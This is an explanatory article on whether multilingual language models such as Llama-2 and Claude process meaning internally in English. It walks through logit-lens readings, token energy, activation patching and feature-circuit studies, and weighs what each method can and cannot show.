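# Do multilingual language models think in English? Internal representations and the concepts of other languages

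## What does it mean to say that a language model thinks in English?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it by having it repeatedly guess the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) to improve the guesses. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models trained further to answer people. Most of them are multilingual, and use the same parameters to continue a sentence in English, French or Chinese.

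Most of a multilingual model's training text is usually in one language, typically English, which is the model's dominant language. In Llama-2, a family of Meta models used in much of the early research on this subject, English accounted for 89.7 percent of the training text, German for 0.17 percent and Chinese for 0.13 percent, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). Yet such models do fairly well in languages they have seen little of, and one popular explanation is that they translate. In 2023 ERR News, an Estonian outlet, reported that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Wendler and colleagues quote the line as typical of what many people, including researchers, seemed to assume without checking.

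Whether language models think in English matters to many people. Users who write mainly in a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. The figure covers adults on individual plans, and OpenAI assigns each user the language they use in the most messages, so someone who writes mostly in English and sometimes in Yoruba counts as an English user. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023. Wendler and colleagues point out that if an assistant works internally in English, English habits of vocabulary, grammar and metaphor could carry over into its answers in other languages, and perhaps English ways of reasoning about time or emotion could too.

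### From a sentence to the next word

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B, a later Meta model, the French opening *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). The model continued with *eau* ("water").

The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, count four for "Colosseum" in the chat version of the same model. English words are more often single tokens than words in other languages. Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2 on simple words that are all single tokens in English, but only 55 percent of the French equivalents were single tokens, along with 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian.

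The model then converts each token into a list of numbers that it learned in training. From there on, it has one list for every position in the text at every layer. Each of these lists is called a latent (also called a "hidden state" or "activation"). In the largest Llama-2 model, a latent has 8,192 numbers, so one can treat it as a point, or a direction, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Points in this space can be near each other or far apart, just as in ordinary space.

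The layers are the steps of processing, 80 of them in that model. Each layer computes something from the latents it receives and adds the result to what is already there. Wendler and colleagues write this as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the latent at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is whatever layer $j$ computes. The function takes in positions up to $i$ and none after it. So the latent at *bateau* cannot draw on the end of the sentence, but the latent at the final *l'* can draw on all of it. At the start this last latent encodes little more than its own token, which could come before thousands of French nouns. Layer by layer it takes up information about a boat, about sailing, about something to sail on.

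After the last layer, the unembedding turns the latent into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It uses a table $U$ with one row of numbers per token (32,000 rows in Llama-2). Multiplying the table by the latent, $z = Uh$, gives each token $t$ a score $z_t$, and the probability of that token is $e^{z_t}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The program picks a token, here *eau*, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next one.

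Roughly, a token scores high when its row points in the same direction as the latent, and in this research "close to a word" means only that. *Eau* and *water* have rows in the same table, and the calculation doesn't label either by language. Latents have the same number of values at every layer, so researchers can apply the unembedding to a latent from a middle layer and see which tokens it is closest to (a method known as the logit lens). For the boat sentence, the latents in the middle layers are closest to *water*.

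The middle layers are those between the layers that read the input and the layers that settle on the output word. Researchers think most of the work on meaning happens there, though the boundaries are vague. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude that uses a refined version of the same method, finds little that a person can interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, while the last few mostly hold the word the model is about to produce. Schut and colleagues say that a model routes through English when the English equivalent of a word appears in the middle layers before the model produces the word in another language.

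### Three claims in one phrase

To say that a language model "thinks in English" could be a claim about geometry, that in the middle layers the model's internal representations (latents) lie closer to English words than to words of the prompt's language. It could also mean that the model writes out its reasoning in English, since many current assistants produce working text before they answer. Or it could mean that the model uses the concepts of English speakers, so that even its answer to a question in Quechua relies on the distinctions made in English. People often confuse these meanings, and the most harmful confusion is to treat the claim about geometry as a claim about concepts.

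The language of a model's written reasoning is the easiest sense of "thinking in English" to separate from the others. The reasoning often drifts towards English. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns that telling a model in German to think in German is unreliable, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes models slipping back into English or Chinese partway through. But the language is easy to change. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering the reasoning into another language by starting it with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". Such a short phrase probably did not replace the model's concepts.

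The working text also doesn't record everything that happens in the latents. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. A model could carry out intermediate steps like this using patterns close to English words and still write all its visible text in Thai.

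Testing the claim about concepts requires a definition of conceptual difference, which here means a difference in what a term applies to and in what one may infer from it. French schoolbooks distinguish a *fleuve*, which flows into the sea, from a *rivière*, which flows into another river, while English speakers call both of them rivers. Someone told that the Loire is a *fleuve* can infer that it reaches the sea, which does not follow from its being a river. *Eau* and *water* are, for everyday purposes, two words for one concept. *Kid* and *child* differ in tone but express the same concept. People who disagree about whether to dam the Loire have different opinions about it but share the concept of a river.

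Associations are harder to classify. *Double Trouble* (2026) uses the example of a wedding dress, which one reader may picture as white and another as red. Both would accept a dress of the other colour as a wedding dress, so the term covers the same things for both readers and only their default guess differs. The researchers trained 40 models, the bilingual ones on English plus one of eight other languages. Adding a second language shifted English concepts on scales such as red versus white by more than English-only models differ from one another. So other languages can influence a model's English concepts, as well as the reverse. Distances between vectors can't show whether such a shift ever becomes a conceptual difference.

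When a model reads *fleuve* and the latent in its middle layers lies closest to *river*, the model may still have more than the English concept. The unembedding can compare a latent only with the tokens in its table, and English has no everyday word for a river that reaches the sea. *River* could therefore rank first even if the latent carried the French distinction in full. Wendler and colleagues found that much of what a middle-layer latent holds lies in directions that hardly affect the next-word scores, which leaves plenty of room for such a distinction, and later layers can still use it. Lincroft and colleagues warn more generally that, with this method, information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

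*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined a model that takes both sound and text as input. Although the recordings and prompts were entirely in English, 38.5 percent of the words closest to the model's middle-layer latents were Chinese and 52.6 percent were English. For a clip of music, the closest words included English *music*, Chinese *yīnyuè*, Spanish *música* and German *Musik*. Few people would conclude from this that the model processed the recordings through Chinese concepts more than a third of the time, and the same caution applies when the closest words are English.

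The reverse inference fails too. A latent might lie closest to *fleuve*, and the model might still treat the word exactly as English speakers treat "river", never inferring that a *fleuve* flows into the sea. Testing this requires checking which rivers the model calls a *fleuve* and what it infers from the word, then comparing the results with how French speakers use it. No measurement on a model can supply the evidence about French speakers.

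The geometry could still matter, because a latent close to *river* may well lead later layers to draw on what the model learned from English text about rivers. English concepts could displace those of other languages in this way, but that has to be shown case by case.

### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

Schut and colleagues distinguish three views of where a multilingual model does its internal processing: in a space centred on English, in a space not tied to any language, or in a separate space for each language.

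If the space is centred on English, English words should show up in the middle layers even when neither the input nor the output is English, for instance when a model translates the French *fleur* into Chinese. Researchers can also test the English-centred view with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers they add to a model's latents to push its output towards a topic, style or attitude. To get more love into a text, for example, they can subtract the latent for "hate" from the latent for "love" and add the result. If the view is right, vectors made from English text should work best, even on French output. "English" here stands for the dominant language in the training data, so a model trained mostly on Chinese should have a Chinese centre.

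The claim that a language model thinks in English has a strong and a weak version, which people often confuse. In the strong version, the model finds the English word, works with that, and translates it into the output language at the end. In the weak version, the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because so much of its training text was in English. The logit lens would show *flower* in both cases, so that result can't tell us which version is right. Wendler and colleagues favour the weak version, and call English a pivot more in a semantic sense than in a purely lexical one.

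If the model uses a shared space, meaning one that belongs to no language, sentences with the same meaning should lie close together in it, whatever their language. Steering vectors should work about equally well whichever language they come from. Activation patching, which copies a latent from one run of a model into another to see its effect, should carry a concept from a French run into a Chinese one. The same features should also respond to the same meaning in different languages. A feature is a direction in the latents that corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as smallness or French text. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained to break latents down into them.

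The remaining view is that a model has a separate space for each language, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running side by side. It predicts that a latent from one language will be of little use in another, and that different parts of the network will matter for each. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count the neurons that matter for each language. They delete single neurons (for them, one row or column in a table of parameters) and check whether the output changes by more than a set amount. If the spaces are separate, the neurons that matter for Thai should barely overlap with those that matter for Swahili. What a model learned from English documents should also be unavailable in Chinese. Llama-2 counts against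 this, because it does well in Chinese even though only 0.13 percent of its training data is Chinese. But 0.13 percent of two trillion tokens is still 2.6 billion, so this evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) recounts a similar, long-running disagreement among cognitive scientists over whether multilingual people draw on one store of concepts that is independent of language or on a separate network of words for each language. In models, multilingual representations are neither fully shared nor fully language-specific, according to the summary of earlier work in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026). The measurements are also open to dispute. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied different instruments to the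 same latents and got different answers about which language the model was working in.

The answer may also differ from one language to the next, and the research has a large gap in low-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues class a language as low-resource when it accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Quechua, spoken in the Andes, Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, and Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, all fall far below that threshold. Wendler and colleagues tested Chinese, German, French and Russian, and Schut and colleagues tested French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Bayazit and colleagues tested up to 27 languages but left out the very low-resource ones. Outside researchers also cannot use the logit lens on ChatGPT, because the method requires access to the model's parameters.

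## What appears when the middle layers are read as words?

Most of the evidence that models route through English comes from the logit lens, which is cheap to run and easy to over-read.

### How the logit lens works

To read the latent at position $i$ after layer $j$, a researcher rescales it to a standard length, as the model itself does before its final step, and then applies the unembedding early:

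$$P_j(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}, \qquad z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(h_i^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the token of interest, $s$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and "norm" is the rescaling. If $j$ is the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction.

For earlier layers, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the reading means. The last latent equals the latent at layer $j$ plus everything the later layers add. If $r_k$ is the addition from layer $k$ and the model has $m$ layers, its real scores are

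$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(h_i^{(j)} + r_{j+1} + \cdots + r_m\right)$$

The logit lens treats everything the later layers add as zero. So reading "flower" at layer 50 of 80 means that the model would have produced "flower" if the last 30 layers had added nothing. Those layers add a good deal, and the model may well produce something else.

The lens can produce sensible words when a model stores its intermediate results in a similar format at every layer. Models often do this, probably because layers add to a latent instead of replacing it. A model could also change the format at every layer and still give the same answers, but the lens would then produce gibberish. When the method first appeared in 2020, it gave sensible guesses for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

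### From *fleur* to 花

In early 2024 Wendler and colleagues used the lens to look for English inside Llama-2. Most later work builds on their study or challenges it.

Their first problem was telling which language a token belongs to. The token "an" is common in English, French and German. They avoided this problem by writing prompts with one obvious next word that belongs to only one language. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, and found 139, mostly nouns. With these words, they could read the probabilities of the Chinese answer and its English equivalent directly from the lens. They also translated the list into German, French and Russian, and removed any word that starts with the same token as the English one, such as *photographier*.

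The words were used in three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* ("flower") and leaves the translation blank. In the repetition task, the model copies a word. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word in a sentence such as "A ___ is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens", translated into the language being tested.

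The *fleur* prompt contains no English. Llama-2's last layer correctly ranks 花 (*huā*, "flower") first, but the middle layers give "flower". Over 353 prompts that asked for a translation into Chinese from German, French or Russian, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose sharply in the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues found this pattern in all three sizes of Llama-2, and later in Mistral-7B, a model from a different company.

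Copying a word shouldn't require knowing what it means, yet for most languages English came first in the repetition task too. Chinese was the exception, with Chinese words appearing alongside the English ones or before them. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is because every Chinese word in the test was a single token, while most of the Russian and German words were not. Their own Estonian results fit this explanation poorly, because only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet Estonian behaved much like Chinese in the copying task and overtook English in the middle layers. When the model translated into Estonian, English words again appeared in the middle layers and Estonian ones only at the end. So the Estonian journalist's quip about last-moment translation does describe what the lens shows for that task.

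Wendler and colleagues then measured how much of a latent the lens registers at all. They call this token energy. It depends on the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Writing $u_t$ for the row of $U$ that belongs to token $t$, the definition is

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of }\cos^2(h, u_t)\text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of }\cos^2(u_s, u_t)\text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

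The numerator measures how well a latent lines up with the vocabulary, and the denominator measures how well the tokens line up with one another, so a latent with a token energy of 100 percent lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. When the 80-layer model was translating into Chinese, latents in its middle layers had a token energy of about 20 percent. Because $E$ is a square root, their average squared cosine with the vocabulary was about 4 percent of a typical token's.

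Token energy and the lens readings together divide the 80 layers into three phases. The table also gives the entropy of the reading, which measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. The entropy would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and 1 bit if the probability were split evenly between two.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language with the higher probability |
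|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

In Wendler and colleagues' interpretation, the model assembles tokens into words and larger units in layers 1 to 40, and has barely begun to predict the next word. In layers 41 to 70 it works with concepts, each of which lies near all the tokens that could express it and nearest to the English one. The last ten layers pick the word in the requested language and discard information no longer needed for the prediction, which is why token energy rises.

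The latents in layers 41 to 70 have a token energy of 20 percent, so they resemble the token for "flower" less than the strong version of the claim predicts. Wendler and colleagues therefore favour the weak version, in which the internal language of Llama-2 is concepts biased towards English rather than English itself. This reading is reasonable, but the measurement doesn't prove it, because a latent that held the English word together with a lot of information about the prompt and the requested language would also have low token energy.

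### Whole sentences in four models

Because people rarely ask an assistant for a single word with one right answer, Schut and colleagues had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the lens readings. In the French sentence about the boat, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* passed through "water", "lake" and "sun", but *du* and *le* did not pass through English. More generally, the models often routed nouns and verbs through English, while Llama-3.1 and Aya-23 seldom did so with prepositions, articles and similar words. Given the Dutch opening *Ze telen hun eigen* ("They grow their own"), "growing" appeared in the lens readings for Llama-3.1 several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb *kweken*. The lens can apparently pick up a word that the model is preparing for later in the sentence, as well as the next word.

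The share of words that went through English varied a good deal between models.

| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The widest gap is in Mandarin, from 41 percent in Aya-23 to 71 percent in Gemma-2. Training on more languages may partly explain why some models route less through English. Schut and colleagues list 23 training languages for Aya-23, including Mandarin, and only English for Gemma-2. *Getting More from Less*, from 2024, reports no English at all in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, a model family that does not centre on English. But French and German are well represented in both Mixtral and Llama-3.1, yet Mixtral has clearly higher figures for both.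 Aya-23 also has more training in Dutch than Llama-3.1 and still routes more of its Dutch words through English. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may route more through English because they have less room for separate representations, but Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and the lowest average in the table.

The percentages depend on what counted as a match. Schut and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each word in its context, along with a list of English words from the lens readings. GPT-4o picked the closest one and graded it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). A grade of 4 or 5 counted as routing through English, so a close synonym was enough. In the examples in its instructions, "turned" gets a 5 for the Dutch *bleek* ("turned out"), while "vessel" gets a 3 for *vaas* ("vase") and doesn't count. The researchers checked 100 gradings by hand and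 found them accurate.

Even with accurate grading, we don't know how often a match would occur by chance. The lists hold a dozen or so words, many of them irrelevant. For example, "turned" appears alongside "cup", "freed" and "laurent". A longer or noisier list gives more opportunities for a match. The procedure also looked only for English, so a word could count as routed through English even if the lens also found the Dutch word in the same layers. And some words are spelled the same in both languages, such as *water* in Dutch and English, so it's impossible to tell which one the lens has found. The table is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much of a model's processing happens near English.

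Schut and colleagues reject the conclusion of Wendler and colleagues that the concepts belong to no language, partly because steering vectors made from English text worked best in their tests. They also suggest ways to reconcile the two studies. Predicting one obvious word differs from writing an open-ended sentence, and a concept present in a latent may play no part in choosing the next word. The two studies disagree less about the lens readings, since both find English words of the right meaning in the middle layers and both are compatible with an English-leaning space of concepts. Schut and colleagues add that the pattern depends heavily on the kind of word, which an experiment made up mostly of nouns could not have shown.

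### What the lens misses

The low token energy in Llama-2's middle layers means that the lens could be missing most of what is there. A small example shows how. Suppose that a latent has only three numbers and the vocabulary only two tokens. The row for the English token is (1, 0, 0), and the row for its equivalent in another language is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Now take two latents:

$$p = (1,\ 0,\ 0.9) \qquad q = (1,\ 0,\ -0.9)$$

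The lens scores a token by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. For $p$, the English token scores $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 + 0 \times 0.9 = 1$ and the other token scores $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0 \times 0.9 = 0.6$. The scores for $q$ are also 1 and 0.6, because both tokens have a zero in third place, so the latent's third number doesn't affect the result. Rescaling changes both latents' scores equally, since $p$ and $q$ have the same length. The lens therefore ranks the English token first in both cases, with identical probabilities.

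Yet the two latents point in very different directions. The cosine between them is $(1 - 0.81)/1.81$, or about 0.10, so they are about 84 degrees apart.

A later layer can use the third number, for example by adding it to the second. Then $p$ becomes (1, 0.9, 0.9), which scores 1 for the English token and 1.32 for the other one, while $q$ becomes (1, −0.9, −0.9), which scores 1 and −0.12. The model now produces the other language's word from $p$ and the English word from $q$, though the lens gave both the same scores one layer earlier. In this example the third number records which language to write in. It could also record a distinction in meaning for which the vocabulary has no token.

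By Wendler and colleagues' formula, $p$ and $q$ both have a token energy of about 74 percent. Latents in the middle layers of Llama-2 have about 20 percent, so they leave much more room for hidden differences than this example does. However, Llama-2's tokens span all 8,192 dimensions, so the lens misses no direction completely. But half of the tokens' variation is in a quarter of the dimensions, so a large difference between two latents can have a very small effect on the scores.

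The lens also shows the same token for different meanings of a word. As He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Readout Prism*, the token "bug" has a single row in the unembedding, whether it means an insect or a fault in a program. They broke the rows down into features and found that in Qwen3.5-2B, insect features contributed more to the score for "bug" in a text about insects, and software features contributed more in a text about software.

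### Is the English in the model or in the lens?

The readings from Llama-2 look clean, but the lens works badly on some other models. Belrose and colleagues could get no plausible predictions from it in the earlier layers of GPT-Neo. It also worked poorly on BLOOM and a small version of OPT, where the top token in more than half the layers was often just the last input token. All three are open models from 2021 and 2022. They argue that this happens because models can represent the same feature differently at different layers, so an unembedding made for the last layer gives wrong readings of earlier ones. Some of the gap between Gemma-2 and Aya-23 could therefore come from how well the lens suits each model.

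Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of one GPT-Neo model, the lens's average predictions differed from the last layer's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one small and one large, differed by less than 0.01 bits on the same measure. If the favoured tokens were mostly English, the lens would show English whatever the model was doing.

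A general bias towards English tokens can't fully explain the *fleur* result, because it would raise "house" and "Tuesday" along with "flower", whereas Llama-2's middle layers favour the English word with the right meaning. The bias could, however, explain why the word with that meaning appears in English. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) proposes a similar explanation. When the researchers removed the direction that kept a model writing in Chinese or Spanish, it went back to English. They suggest that the unembedding leans towards English because English dominated the training text, and that the later layers have to counteract this to produce any other language. If so, layer 50 may read as "flower" simply because the model hasn't yet added a language to the concept.

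A more basic complaint is that a lens reading shows what a latent resembles, not what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models from within, describes the lens as correlational for this reason, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* treats its own lens results as only suggestive. One remedy is to compare the lens with activation patching, which tests causes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) ran both on the same prompts. For a pair that went from English to Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the lens gave the Latin alphabet about half the probability up to layer 15 and 94 percent by layer 19. English function words, such as "the" and "of", rose from about 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic stayed at 10 percent or below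 until layer 23 and reached 97 percent by layer 33. Patching showed mostly the same timing. The results support the view that the middle layers default to English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet before the model commits to the language it will write in.

This is the best available reply to the objection that the lens shows only resemblance. But English was one half of each of these pairs, so an English default is less striking here than it is with *fleur*. The rise of English function words need not contradict Schut and colleagues' finding that models seldom route such words through English, because the two studies measured different things. Schut and colleagues looked for the English equivalent of the specific word the model went on to write, whereas *Language Defaults Before Content* added up the probability of all English function words, whether or not they matched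 anything in the output.

Bayazit and colleagues used a check that doesn't involve the vocabulary. For each layer, they fitted a statistical model of where latents from texts in each language tend to lie, then used it to identify which language's region a new latent falls into. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, this method already favoured the language of the prompt, while the logit lens still gave a lot of weight to English. The two methods differed less in Apertus, the most multilingual model they tested. But they also reproduced the central result of Wendler and colleagues, finding that Llama-2 often kept a high probability on English words when translating between two other languages. Aya-23 did this less than Llama-2, and Apertus did it least.

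The results from the regions and the lens can both be correct. A latent from a French prompt can carry many traces of French spelling and grammar, and so fall among other French latents, while its meaning is closest to an English word. The toy latents show that this is possible. Bayazit and colleagues say that the methods pick up different aspects of the same processing, and they decline to name a single internal language.

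A better lens might seem to be the way out. Belrose and colleagues built one, the tuned lens, which first adjusts each latent to the format of the last layer:

$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(A_j h_i^{(j)} + b_j\right)$$

The tuned lens uses a separate table $A_j$ and vector $b_j$ for each layer, trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This largely removes the bias towards particular tokens. But Wendler and colleagues rejected it because it can hide English in the middle layers. The final prediction for the *fleur* prompt is 花, so a lens trained to match final predictions will tend to show 花 in those layers even if the latent there is closest to "flower". When Bayazit and colleagues tried the tuned lens, the readings shifted towards the languages of the task, and they think the lens may partly be erasing the evidence of English.

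The output of lenses of this type also depends on the text they are fitted on. He and colleagues fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same latents from Ministral-3-8B. At one layer the two lenses disagreed about the top token for every prompt, and one could show a word in English while the other showed it in Chinese. When they refitted a lens on more text in the same language, the top token at that layer changed for at most 10 percent of prompts. The plain logit lens doesn't have this problem, because it isn't fitted. But the result shows that the language of a decoded word is weak evidence about the language of the computation. In Qwen3.5-9B, lenses fitted on English and on German disagreed about the top token for up to 87 percent of prompts, yet at one layer the same feature contributed most to both lenses' choices in 81 percent of cases.

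## Is the middle of the model English, or shared by all its languages?

Activation patching can show what a latent does, which the logit lens can't. Researchers run a model on two prompts, a source and a target. Partway through the target run, they overwrite one latent with a latent from the same layer of the source run, then let the remaining layers work as usual:

$$h_{i}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

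Here $T$ is the target prompt, $S$ is the source prompt, and $i$ and $i'$ are positions in them. If the output changes to something from the source prompt, the copied latent held that information and the later layers used it.

### Changing the language and the concept separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched the smallest Llama-2 model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. In their main example, the source prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the latent at the last position, just before the model writes its answer, from the source prompt to the target prompt. They did this at each layer in turn, using 200 pairs of prompts.

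| Layer of the copied latent | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese (柠檬) |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian (*limone*) |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian (*libro*) |

Up to layer 11, the copied latent holds little more than a marker of where the answer goes, so copying it doesn't change the output. At layers 12 to 16 it holds the output language but not yet the concept, so the model later takes "lemon" from the target prompt and writes it in Italian. From layer 17 the latent holds both.

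To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated. They replaced the latent there at one layer and every later layer. When the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

These results don't yet show that the concept is free of language. The model could hold "German book" as one inseparable thing and have a routine for turning it into Chinese, with another routine for every other pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. For each concept, they took latents from five prompts, which translated it from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If a latent is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$, the average over $k$ prompts is

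$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the concept and mixes only the parts specific to each language. If the concept and the language were inseparable, the average would be unusable for translation.

Across 200 pairs of prompts, the averaged latent gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than a latent from a single pair of languages did. Averaging five different prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain, so the variety of languages mattered. Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging acts like a majority vote, in which the other languages outvote one where the model maps a word badly. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B. The model could also write a dictionary-style definition from an averaged latent, and this definition was about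 as good as the one it wrote when given the word itself.

Some of the gain may not reflect better translation. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, with 398 concepts instead of about 100. They scored whole words because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. For most language pairs, averaged latents again did as well as ordinary translation or better. But when the researchers checked the answers by hand, they found that some improvements came from a change in behaviour. Without a patch, the model tends to copy the French *coin* ("corner") into English as "coin", and it may translate *femme* as "woman" where the answer key has "wife". A patch can stop the copying or select the other sense without making the model any better at translating.

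Even with that discount, averaging is good evidence against a separate space for each language, but it doesn't show whether the shared space is neutral or English-centred. Suppose the concept part is a neutral concept plus a push towards English, $z_C = c + e$. Every latent in the average then contains $e$, so the average does too. A model that replaced each foreign word with the English "book" would also pass the test, although none of the prompts in the main experiment contained English.

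### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the same short prompt, which asks for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's latents down into features and worked out which features influence which others as the model produces its answer. They call this network of features a circuit.

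The three circuits were very similar. Features for smallness respond to "small", *petit* and 小, and features for antonyms respond to the request for an opposite. Together they activate features that promote words meaning "large". Other features track the language of the prompt, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text, and determine whether the answer is "large", *grand* or 大.

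The researchers then replaced each set of features in turn. When they suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the original prompt used. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the original prompt's language. When they swapped the features that track the language, the answer changed language but still meant "large".

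In the first swap, the researchers set the synonym features to six times the strength they reach in a real synonym prompt, though the answer flipped at about four times. This threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the model uses the same machinery for each. But the swap failed at natural strength, which suggests that the features account for only part of how the model represents "opposite". The antonym features also seem to act on "large" mainly by changing which earlier words the model draws on, and the method can't trace that step.

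The circuits also overlap less than they appear to in the simplified diagrams. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three circuits.

Three short prompts are not much to generalise from, so the researchers also took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages at each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If two versions each activate 100 features and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or a third. For comparison, they did the same with unrelated paragraphs. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared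 far more. The overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script.

Anthropic concludes that the features in the middle are multilingual, but that English is the default output. The features that promote "large" in any language connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages. The model relies more on extra French-specific features to produce *grand* than on English-specific features to produce "large". An English quotation mark promotes "large" mostly by suppressing features that would hold back the English word and favour its equivalents in other languages.

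A shared concept of largeness can have a shorter route to the English word than to the French one without being an English concept. Most people would not call this thinking in English. The shorter route could also explain the English words in the logit lens readings.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, which weakens the case for sharing. Moving them into French and Chinese runs would also work if the model were already operating in English during those runs. Moving features from a Chinese prompt into an English one, at the same strength, would be a fairer test of whether the languages have equal status.

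### Grammar that languages share, and grammar they don't

Grammar offers a way around this problem, because languages can share grammatical categories that English barely has. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features of grammatical number, gender, tense and similar categories in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, across 23 languages. For each category and language, they trained a simple classifier on the model's middle layer to detect the category, such as whether a text contained a plural. They then selected the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

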